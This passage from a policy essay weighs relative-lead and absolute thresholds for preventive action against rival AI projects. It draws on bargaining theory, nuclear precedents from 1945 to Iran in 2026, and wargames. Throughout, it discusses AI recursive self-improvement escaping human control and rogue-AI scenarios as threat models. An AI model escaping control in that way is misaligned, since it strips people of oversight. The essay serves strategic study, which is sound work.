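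The follow-up also proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This part of Amodei's plan is the closest to an absolute threshold, because it would restrict the leading laboratories whether or not China kept up. But he rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His plan would therefore slow progress toward higher capabilities without permanently forbidding them.

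Karpf doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. If every company slows down, the company in front stays in front. The same objection applies between countries. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want a mutual deal, and think the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get one.

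A deal of the kind they describe would have to close the gap, or at least leave China able to close it. If the United States carried out its threat to throttle China's AI, the gap would widen instead, possibly past a relative-lead threshold that China had set for preventive action. American negotiators would then be pressuring China in the way most likely to provoke an attack. If China had set an absolute threshold, throttling would not cross it, though China might retaliate for other reasons.

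Parrack's proposal would narrow the gap between models while preserving an American advantage of about nine to one in computing power. The United States could therefore speed up again if China cheated, which makes the proposal attractive to Washington but less so to Beijing. Even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could use its extra computing power to build a large lead quickly if it broke the agreement. China might therefore want a limit on computing power too, or much closer inspection of American data centres than the United States would need in China.

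The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two governments to raise a slowdown at their September meeting, because important groups might ignore the idea until a government took it seriously. It thinks an agreement would need mutual self-interest but not trust. The measures Trump and Xi have agreed to so far (the dialogue, the safety channel, and human involvement in military decisions) would not freeze or close the gap, or cap the level. The safety channel could still be useful at parity. If each government had only a few months to respond to a breakout, it might mistake an accident at a rival's laboratory for the start of one, and a quick explanation could prevent an unnecessary attack.

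Britain has proposed broader principles. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The resulting "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. If states took human control to forbid this, the compact would cap AI capability at roughly the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, but it would cap very little if each government decided for itself what counted as human control. The compact does not address the gap in capability between the leading states.

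### States outside the leading pair

Britain plans to pursue its compact while it leads the G20 in 2027, which would bring in many countries that are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing. Most of these countries would still be far behind if the United States and China were level. If Russia were three years behind both, and Moscow set its threshold at a twelve-month lead, both would have crossed it even if neither was ahead of the other. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, and in this case it would have two targets instead of one.

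A joint slowdown by the United States and China would help countries further behind if they did not have to slow down too. If the two leaders advanced at half the ordinary pace while a third country, 36 months behind, advanced at the full pace, the gap would shrink to 12 months in four years. Few countries have the computing power to keep up that pace, but if one succeeded, there would be three projects that could lose control of their AI. If each had an independent risk of 10%, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 27%. The United States and China would therefore have a reason to hold back everyone else, and other countries might then see the agreement as a way for the two to dominate them together.

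Parity between the leaders could still give a weaker country some protection, since each leader would have a reason to stop the other from taking it over. But the leaders might instead compete for influence over it or agree to divide such countries between them. If nuclear powers remain unwilling to risk nuclear war over other people's territory, as Goldstein and Salib argued in 2025, a country without nuclear weapons has much less reason than China to feel safe at parity.

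Countries outside the pair also bear the risk that either leader loses control of its AI, and they have little say over the safeguards. An absolute threshold suits them because a country with no frontier project already complies, so the leaders can't accuse it of using the rule to get ahead, as they could accuse each other. But it has much less power to enforce the rule, and its intelligence agencies may find it harder to learn what the leading laboratories are doing.

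*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes that middle powers work together to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Among them, the Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories need, and South Korea makes much of the memory in AI chips. A coalition that threatened to withhold these products from any state that crossed an agreed line would not have to take sides between the United States and China.

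The coalition would be hard to hold together. Several likely members depend on the United States for their defence, and either superpower could punish one member to discourage the rest. Each member would also be tempted to let the others bear the cost of lost trade. Economic pressure also works slowly, because data centres keep running after deliveries of new chips stop. The coalition would therefore have to set its threshold well below an intelligence recursion.

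Even if the coalition treated both leaders alike, its threat to cut off chips and equipment might affect them differently. China is already working to replace foreign supplies of both, so a cut-off could eventually hurt American projects more than Chinese ones. If the two leaders had been level, the coalition's attempt to enforce a cap would then have put China ahead.

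## Check the choice against earlier preventive action

Either threshold deters only if governments will attack a rival that crosses it. The best evidence on whether they will comes from the history of nuclear weapons. Since 1945, governments have repeatedly considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and a few have done so.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. Either they hide how strong they are or how willing they are to fight in order to get better terms, or one of them may have good reason to break any agreement later. Preventive war is an example of the second problem.

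In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) restates Fearon's model of preventive war. Two states share something worth 1 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, but the war permanently destroys a fraction f of its value. The rising state would win a war today with probability p and a war next year with probability p + g.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − f) a year. If it waits, the rising state can demand (p + g)(1 − f), which is what it would expect from a war next year, and the declining state keeps the rest. A declining state that cares mainly about the long run therefore attacks when

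g(1 − f) > f

Suppose p and g are both 0.3 and f is 0.1 (the numbers here and in the table are illustrations). A war today would give the declining state 0.63 a year and the rising state 0.27, so both would prefer a permanent split of 0.68 and 0.32. But next year the rising state could expect 0.54 from a war, so it would no longer accept 0.32. The declining state foresees this and attacks because waiting would leave it with only 0.46.

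| Share of the prize that war destroys (f) | Smallest shift in power that makes an attack worthwhile (g) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 or more | None is large enough |

A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what two states are competing for, so in this model no change in AI could justify starting one. Limited sabotage does less damage, so a much smaller change could justify it if the attacker was confident that it would stay limited.

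Powell also shows that a shift leads to war only if it is large within a single round of bargaining. If f is 0.1, a shift of 0.3 in one year leads to war, but the same shift spread over six years need not, because the rising state can offer enough each year to keep the peace.

This is a problem for a relative-lead threshold, which measures an existing gap, because the motive for preventive war comes from an expected shift in power. A follower that has been twelve months behind for years, and expects to stay there, gains nothing in this model by fighting now. A follower only four months behind may have a strong reason to attack if it expects the leader to begin an intelligence recursion next month. Under a twelve-month rule, the first follower would attack and the second would not. A ban on recursion sets the threshold closer to the moment when power starts to shift, though MIRI considers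 even that too late.

A steady gap can also lead to war because, as Powell points out, a state may find it cheaper to try to eliminate a threat than to pay for enough forces to deter it forever. A follower that could stay safe only by rebuilding its cyber defences and dispersing its missiles every year might eventually decide to attack.

Better information does not always help either. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it grew less willing to accommodate him as it became more certain. Inspections could calm a government that overestimated its rival's AI, but they could also confirm that the rival was about to pull far ahead.

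The declining state needs a promise that the rising state will still want to keep once it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why the United States would find it hard to make such a promise. Its behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a later government might want different things. Breaking the promise would damage its reputation, but that damage could look small beside the gains from dominating everyone else. However, Chinese leaders might doubt that AI could bring such dominance, that the United States would achieve it, or that the United States would use that dominance to destroy their state. If they do, even a modest assurance could make war look like the worse choice.

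### How likely RAND thinks an attack is

The fullest application of this theory to AI is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). RAND later reissued it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the study's four variables in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*): the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting.

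An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be quick and the first mover's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a follower has time to adapt. Governments can make attacks less effective by spreading AI development over several well-protected data centres instead of a few vital sites.

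Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* places their estimate at the low end of the debate and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's two reasons and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory helps identify which factors matter, but it doesn't provide the numbers needed to estimate the risk.

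The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an attack. The first two of Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it saw the United States heading for superintelligence alone. Because that figure includes sabotage that never leads to war and assumes that the United States really is far ahead, someone could accept it and still think war unlikely.

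Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the most likely attacker is the leader, which cannot use a relative-lead threshold. It would attack because a follower was about to reach a level that the leader had already reached, in effect applying an absolute threshold to everyone except itself. A follower may have better options than attacking. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would cut off the research that China hoped to copy.

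### The shrinking American lead, 1945–54

The United States was the first country to face this choice with nuclear weapons, and it did so as the leader. It alone had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it expected its advantage to keep shrinking. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials took the idea of preventive war much more seriously than people had assumed.

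Some American officials publicly raised the idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that the United States might start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954 his government's basic security policy had ruled out preventive war.

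The trigger in this case was the leader's fear of losing its lead, whereas a relative-lead threshold is for a follower that fears its rival's growing lead. The lead was also hard to measure. Between 1949 and 1954 the American stockpile grew from about 170 weapons to about 1,700, while the Soviet stockpile grew from one to roughly 150. The ratio fell from 170 to one to about 11 to one, but the difference increased ninefold, so a government watching only the difference would have thought its position was improving. Washington's main concern was that Soviet bombers could do more and more damage to American cities.

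The United States did not attack, but its fears still affected what it did. Trachtenberg argues that it was cautious about widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51, when it felt weak, and more willing to escalate once it had rearmed. A government may therefore take bigger risks in other disputes while it has the advantage, even if it never carries out a preventive attack.

The Soviet Union became the nuclear equal of the United States without the catastrophe that the advocates of preventive war expected. This supports Eisenhower's decision not to attack, but it doesn't prove the danger was small, because the two countries came close to war over Cuba in 1962.

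### China's bomb, 1960–64

By the early 1960s the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. No relative-lead rule could have justified an attack on China, because China was not going to overtake any nuclear power. American officials worried about what China might do with even a few bombs. This is the closest early case to an absolute threshold, although the United States did not apply it to its allies Britain and France.

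In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to describe American planning against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had meanwhile considered options ranging from sabotage to air attack.

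Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, made the strongest case against acting. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, which would be politically damaging and might only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but agreed to reconsider if the United States and China went to war for some other reason. China carried out its first test on 16 October.

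Washington had poor information even about a nuclear programme it was watching closely. In August 1964, American intelligence wrongly estimated that China's first test would probably come after the end of the year. Analysts also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium, so the analysts had misjudged which facilities mattered most. An attack on the facilities they considered most important might have left China with the material it needed for a bomb.

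Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing. Robert Johnson was right that the United States could live with a small Chinese arsenal, and an attack might have prevented the later improvement in relations. His argument would apply to an AI project that crossed a threshold but remained easy to contain, though not to one whose builders might lose control of it.

### Iraq's reactor, 1981

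By contrast, on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. This threshold was absolute but applied only to Israel's enemies, since most governments believed that Israel already had nuclear weapons.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to examine what followed the attack on the Osirak reactor. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Iraqi scientists had explored their options, but Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. It relied on enriching uranium, which was harder and slower than using a reactor but easier to hide. The programme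 was very inefficient, yet after ten years it had brought Iraq close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

The attack therefore gave Iraq a slower route to the bomb and a stronger reason to take it. A simple calculation shows when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose a project is R months from the threshold, an attack sets it back by D months, and its owner responds by working m times as fast. It now needs (R + D)/m months, so the attack has brought the danger closer if

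m > 1 + D/R

For example, if an AI project is 24 months from the threshold and an attack delays it by six months, the attack backfires if the owner then speeds up by more than 25%. If the project is only six months away, the same attack backfires only if the owner more than doubles its pace. By this measure, early attacks are more likely to backfire than late ones, particularly if the project had a low priority before the attack, because a laboratory already working as fast as it can has less room to speed up.

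### Iran since June 2025

When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, the programme was much further along than Iraq's had been. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% typical of weapons. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

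The attackers again responded to a level of capability, and they acted before Iran took the final step. Iran had spent years just short of that step. Under a 2015 agreement, it had kept enrichment below 4% and accepted inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then raised enrichment in stages, reaching 60% in 2021. Each increase shortened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, without giving its rivals an obvious moment to respond. A project just below an AI threshold could advance in the same way.

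President Trump said the attacks had obliterated the main sites. In July the Pentagon estimated they had set the programme back by up to two years. The attacks also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted.

The ceasefire lasted until the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A conflict that began with attacks on nuclear sites had spread to commercial computing in countries that had not started it. The renewed attacks also suggest that a deterrer may have to attack more than once. If an attack only delays a project and makes it more secret, the attacker will soon face the same decision again with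 less information.

### Protecting parity by treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the fear of falling behind in another way, by agreeing in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country with good defences might attack first and then shoot down the few missiles its rival had left, so the treaty kept both countries open to retaliation. Each could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. Each used satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

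The treaty was meant to preserve a balance, but it held both countries to the same fixed limit, so neither had to measure the balance itself. Satellites could check that limit much more easily than they could compare the two countries' overall strength. States that fear an AI gap could similarly limit something that produces the gap, such as computing power, without having to agree on how many months ahead anyone is.

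Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses this Cold War logic. In his view, the nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. The treaty supports his argument, since it made a first strike less attractive and did not require either side to threaten the other's laboratories.

The treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Washington had time to argue for six years because one radar would not have given the Soviet Union a usable national defence. In Gan's simulation, a state that discovers a secret AI programme may have only a few months before its rival overtakes it.

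The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. By then the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was much weaker. The theory of preventive war predicts this kind of problem, because a state that becomes much stronger has less reason to keep a bargain it made with an equal.

### What larger samples show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that this was more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state developing the weapons was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests differed greatly.

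All three factors concern the relationship between the states or the type of government, not how advanced the programme was or how large a lead it would bring. Governments have worried about who was getting a bomb as well as about the bomb itself. A threat to disable any dangerous AI project "whoever owns it" would therefore break with past behaviour, and a friendly country that crossed the threshold might reasonably expect to be left alone. On these findings, the United States and China are a fairly likely pair for preventive action, because they fought in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and their interests often conflict.

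There have been few actual attacks, and many took place during wars that had already begun, including the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1991. The sample also can't show how often threats worked, because a government that never started a nuclear programme for fear of attack would not appear as a success for deterrence.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model the timing of preventive attacks when one state can invest in nuclear weapons and another sees its progress only imperfectly. The second state has little reason to fight while the programme is far from success, but becomes willing to attack when it believes success is near. Because this belief may be wrong, it may attack a programme that posed no danger or fail to attack one that did.

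Waiting can make sense. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is certain to work and costs 20, a successful programme would cost the deterrer 100, and the rival has a 12% chance each year of giving up by itself. The deterrer does better to wait another year as long as the programme's chance of succeeding in that year is below 3%. With a slow programme, the deterrer might have years to monitor that chance as it approaches 3%. If AI research suddenly ran ten times faster, the chance could pass 3% between one intelligence report and the next.

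### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear facilities are specialised, and a government can usually tell a weapons plant from a hospital. Military and civilian AI are much harder to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the two uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so checking an arms agreement would require access to both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware. These standards would help an inspector identify what an army was using, but they would be less useful to a deterrer worried about a recursion, which could happen entirely inside a commercial laboratory.

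Israel and the United States attacked programmes that belonged to the Iraqi and Iranian governments, whereas the leading American AI projects also differ in that they belong to companies. Rival governments may not care about the difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If China applied a threshold to the United States, it might therefore hold Washington responsible for a breakthrough that American officials had not ordered and did not yet know about.

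Copying also makes an attack on AI less reliable. Israel could destroy Osirak because there was only one reactor and Iraq could not copy it. A laboratory can store copies of a trained model in several countries, so destroying a data centre may slow the next model without removing the current one. Iran's enriched uranium posed a similar problem, because inspectors lost track of it after the attack, but the uranium could not be copied. Mazarr adds that crippling either country's AI would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which he thinks neither could do without nuclear weapons.

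AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, but this difference matters less than it first appears, because a test comes too late for prevention. The explosions of 1949 and 1964 showed every government at about the same time that the Soviet Union and China had the bomb, whereas AI advances in small steps and, as Rendall and colleagues note, is harder to count than planes or missiles. For preventive action, though, Israel and the United States had to rely on evidence about reactors and enrichment. They argued about what that evidence meant, much as governments now argue about whether AI has automated research.

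The targets were also much less dangerous to attack. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed them, and neither did China when American officials considered attacking it. The Soviet Union had them after 1949, and the United States never attacked it. A state that attacked American or Chinese AI would risk being destroyed in return, unless AI had already weakened the target country's nuclear forces. The closest precedent for a superpower deciding whether to attack another's most important technology is therefore the American debate from 1949 to 1954 over attacking the Soviet Union, which ended in a decision not to attack.

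## Combine the thresholds and check the time they leave

Governments have seldom attacked rivals' nuclear programmes. A state that threatens AI projects will probably also want to save attacks for the worst cases, and combining the two thresholds may help it do so. It could act if a rival crosses either threshold, act only if a rival crosses both, or respond to each differently. Some strategists would rather set no threshold and rely on resilience or promises.

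### Either threshold, both, or a different response to each

The table applies the three combinations to the four cases of gap and level, again using a twelve-month lead and an intelligence recursion as the thresholds.

| Gap | Level | Act on either | Act only on both | Different response to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large | Low | Attack | Nothing | Bargaining and trade measures |
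| Small | High | Attack | Nothing | Threat of attack |
| Large | High | Attack | Attack | Threat of attack, plus bargaining over the gap |

Whether an attack would be a mistake depends on two disputed questions: whether a large lead endangers the follower, and whether a recursion is likely to escape control. Suppose a large lead brings a 50% chance of subjugation if Pimpale is right about nuclear forces, but 10% if Fearon is. A recursion has a 50% chance of escaping control if it is as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but 10% if people can check each generation of AI. A project without a recursion has a 2% chance. As before, an attack is worthwhile only if the total chance of disaster is above 40%, and the deterrer has no recursion of its own. (All these figures are illustrations.)

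The next table counts each rule's mistakes across the four cases. A false alarm is an attack that was not worthwhile, and a miss is a failure to make a worthwhile attack.

| Large lead dangerous? | Recursion dangerous? | Relative rule alone | Absolute rule alone | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 false alarms | 2 false alarms | 3 false alarms | 1 false alarm |
| Yes | No | None | 1 false alarm, 1 miss | 1 false alarm | 1 miss |
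| No | Yes | 1 false alarm, 1 miss | None | 1 false alarm | 1 miss |
| Yes | Yes | 1 miss | 1 miss | None | 2 misses |

A government that is sure that only one of the dangers is real should use the threshold for that danger and ignore the other. A government that is unsure has reason to combine them. If it acts when either threshold is crossed, it never misses a danger but may attack a project it could have tolerated. If it acts only when both are crossed, it rarely attacks by mistake, but it leaves alone two evenly matched recursions that may both be out of control.

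The two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. On the earlier scale, where an attack does 20 units of harm and works half the time, attacking a project with a 10% chance of disaster makes the expected outcome worse by 15. Failing to attack one with a 50% chance makes it worse by only 5, so on these figures a cautious government would wait until a project crossed both thresholds. If the dangerous projects had a 90% chance of disaster, each failure to attack would make the expected outcome worse by 25, and attacking when a project crossed either threshold would look much better.

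Poor intelligence widens the difference between the combinations. Suppose each measurement has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that a rival has crossed its line. If the errors are independent and the rival has crossed neither line, a government that acts on either measurement will get a false alarm 19% of the time, and one that waits for both will get one 1% of the time. But if each measurement detects a real crossing 90% of the time, a government that acts on either will notice a project over both lines 99% of the time, compared with 81% for one that waits for both. In practice the errors would often coincide, because the same spies and tests would supply both measurements.

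Acting only when both thresholds are crossed also gives the leader a dangerous way to avoid attack. After beginning a recursion, the leader can give its system to the follower. This closes the gap and creates a second recursion. In the racing game described earlier, requiring both thresholds has the same effect as the relative rule, because two states racing side by side cross only the absolute threshold. Acting when either threshold is crossed has the same effect as the absolute rule.

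The third combination seems the most sensible, because a government can justify a mild response at a much lower risk of disaster than it would need to justify an attack. Suppose trade pressure means a loss of 2 for the follower and has a one-in-five chance of getting the leader to share or slow down enough to remove the danger. The pressure is then worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10%. A large lead without a recursion carries a risk of about 12% even if Fearon is right, so the follower should bargain but not attack. If Pimpale is right, the risk is 51%, and bargaining alone may be too weak. The follower could allow for this by announcing that it would treat a lead as a grave threat once it could no longer count on its own nuclear forces surviving an attack.

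The follower has to choose its trade measures carefully. It could withhold materials that the leader needs, such as the rare-earth magnets that came up in the American argument over chip sales, and ask for chips or inspections in return. A leader that expects to gain a great deal from its lead may accept the losses these measures cause.

When a project reaches a dangerous level, the deterrer must also decide what to demand. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already above the safe level keeps creating risk during a pause. Stopping further research would therefore leave some of the danger in place, so the deterrer might have to demand that the rival switch the system off.

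### How long each rule leaves to respond

A threshold is useful only if the deterrer has time to respond after a rival crosses it. Suppose 24 months of ordinary progress separate each trigger from disaster. Under a relative rule, the trigger might be a 12-month lead, and a 36-month lead would be decisive. Under an absolute rule, the trigger might be the start of a project's recursion, and the project would become uncontrollable after another 24 months' worth of progress.

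If the leader's research runs k times faster than usual and the follower's does not speed up, the leader makes k months of progress each calendar month and the gap grows by k − 1 months. The relative rule therefore leaves 24/(k − 1) calendar months, and the absolute rule leaves 24/k. The last column shows the time left if the government moves the absolute threshold earlier, so that the margin is 48 months of progress instead of 24.

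| Speed of the leader's research (k) | Relative rule | Absolute rule | Absolute rule with twice the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| 10 | 2.7 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |

The relative rule leaves an extra year at twice the usual speed, but only about eight extra days at ten times the usual speed. At that higher speed, doubling the margin of the absolute rule adds more than two months. Governments that expect a fast recursion should therefore focus more on how early to set the threshold than on which type to use.

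The table may overstate the time left, because k would probably rise during a recursion. If research started at twice the usual speed and doubled in speed every month, the absolute rule would leave 3.2 months instead of 12, and the relative rule 3.4 instead of 24. But if the follower's research also sped up, the gap would grow more slowly, so the relative rule would leave more time, though the absolute rule would not.

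A gradual response uses up this time. Hendrycks and colleagues order their possible attacks from small and covert to large and open. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, explains that starting small gives the rival a chance to back down, so the deterrer may not need to go further. But if a government allows two months for each of three steps, it needs six months, which it will have only if k is 4 or less under the absolute rule, or 5 or less under the relative rule. Helping the follower catch up is no quicker. Cottier and Bye, in their estimate for Horinger, allowed four months between the sale of a chip and its use, which is longer than either rule leaves at k = 10.

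A government could keep six months to respond at k = 10 by setting its threshold earlier, but it would need a margin of 60 months under the absolute rule or 54 under the relative rule, and neither is practical. If a lead of 36 months is decisive, a follower needing a 54-month margin would have to act while it was still 18 months ahead of its rival. The United States has already crossed any threshold below its present lead of about eight months, so a threshold it has yet to cross allows a margin of at most 28 months. That is enough for a six-month response only if k is below about 5.7.

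An early absolute threshold would forbid AI that people already use. Suppose the dangerous level is two years of ordinary progress beyond today's best systems. A margin of 60 months would set the threshold at the level AI had reached in late 2023, so almost every model now in ordinary use would be illegal. Abecassis prefers early thresholds and accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits. But delaying future systems would be easier to defend than requiring companies and governments to switch off existing ones.

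Preparation can save time without moving the threshold. If inspectors are already in place and the two governments have agreed on what counts as a crossing, they may need six weeks instead of six months. Six weeks would fit within the time either rule leaves, even at k = 10.

### What exercises show about sabotage and time

Nobody has tried a threshold for AI in practice, but players have tested similar threats in simulated crises. In the tabletop games mentioned earlier, the United States and China slowed each other's projects with covert sabotage, but Abecassis never saw spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development altogether. He calls his sample limited.

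In the timing example, sabotage that halved both countries' research speed would roughly double the time left. At k = 10, the absolute rule would leave 4.8 months instead of 2.4, and the relative rule 5.3 instead of 2.7. The extra time could be very valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate. But if states sabotage each other constantly, regardless of the gap between them or their level of capability, a rival gains nothing by staying below a threshold. For its threat to work, a deterrer has to refrain from sabotage until the rival crosses the threshold, which these players usually failed to do.

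*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a larger set of games, 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held over four years. In these games, races were destabilising and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI but didn't stop it, so a follower that relies on trade measures should expect delay at best. It was also difficult to align companies' interests with their governments', which matters for any deal in which a government promises to keep its own companies below a threshold.

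RAND runs shorter exercises in which players advise the US government during an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at roughly 13 players a run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which the players' advice depended heavily on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a big advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Officials with the same intelligence about a gap might therefore want to attack if they thought k was 10, but tolerate the gap if they thought k was 2.

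In four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, players had to respond to a crisis without knowing who or what was behind it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The same problem would arise with a project that crossed both thresholds. A deterrer that feared domination would want to weaken the rival government, but one that feared a rogue AI might need that government's help to shut the system down. This is another reason to decide in advance what each threshold is for.

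Exercises like these are more useful for finding overlooked problems than for predicting what states will do. Players do not face the consequences of the wars they start. RAND's players also advise the US government, so their choices are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

Formal models have some of the same limits, but one produces a result on sabotage similar to that of the games. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome and that pre-emption makes the rivalry less stable. When Root adds dangers that both states share, such as misaligned AI or its spread to other actors, conditions for cooperation can appear. An absolute threshold, which mainly concerns shared dangers, may therefore be easier to negotiate than a relative one.

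### Strategies that need no trigger

If neither threshold leaves enough time, a government may do better to prepare for a rival's AI than to threaten it. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options as possible for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons.

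This avoids having to decide when a rival has crossed a line, and nobody has to attack anyone. But the United States would still need good intelligence. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, says the strategy includes a new agency to respond to AI threats and a national intelligence centre for AI. It objects that RAND doubts states can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, yet expects the new centre to spot dangerous applications in time. The objection is only partly fair. A weapon usually has to leave the laboratory before it threatens anyone, and factories and tests are easier to see than a change in how researchers work, though software for finding submarines might leave no such trace.

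Speed is a bigger problem. If a new defence takes a year to build and the rival's research runs ten times faster than usual, the defence will face weapons based on ten years of ordinary progress. Rideout should work well against a rival that is moderately ahead and improving steadily, but it offers less protection against a recursion, where thresholds also leave very little time.

Mazarr thinks that case is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. Even after a breakthrough, a country would need years to test discoveries and manufacture products. If so, no country would gain complete dominance all at once, and there would be no obvious moment when an attack was justified. Mazarr adds that a threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked,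 it could prevent the attack.

His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on AI progress and accidents, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its society more resilient. Resilience, the most important part, includes dispersing and hardening AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and training people to cope when systems fail.

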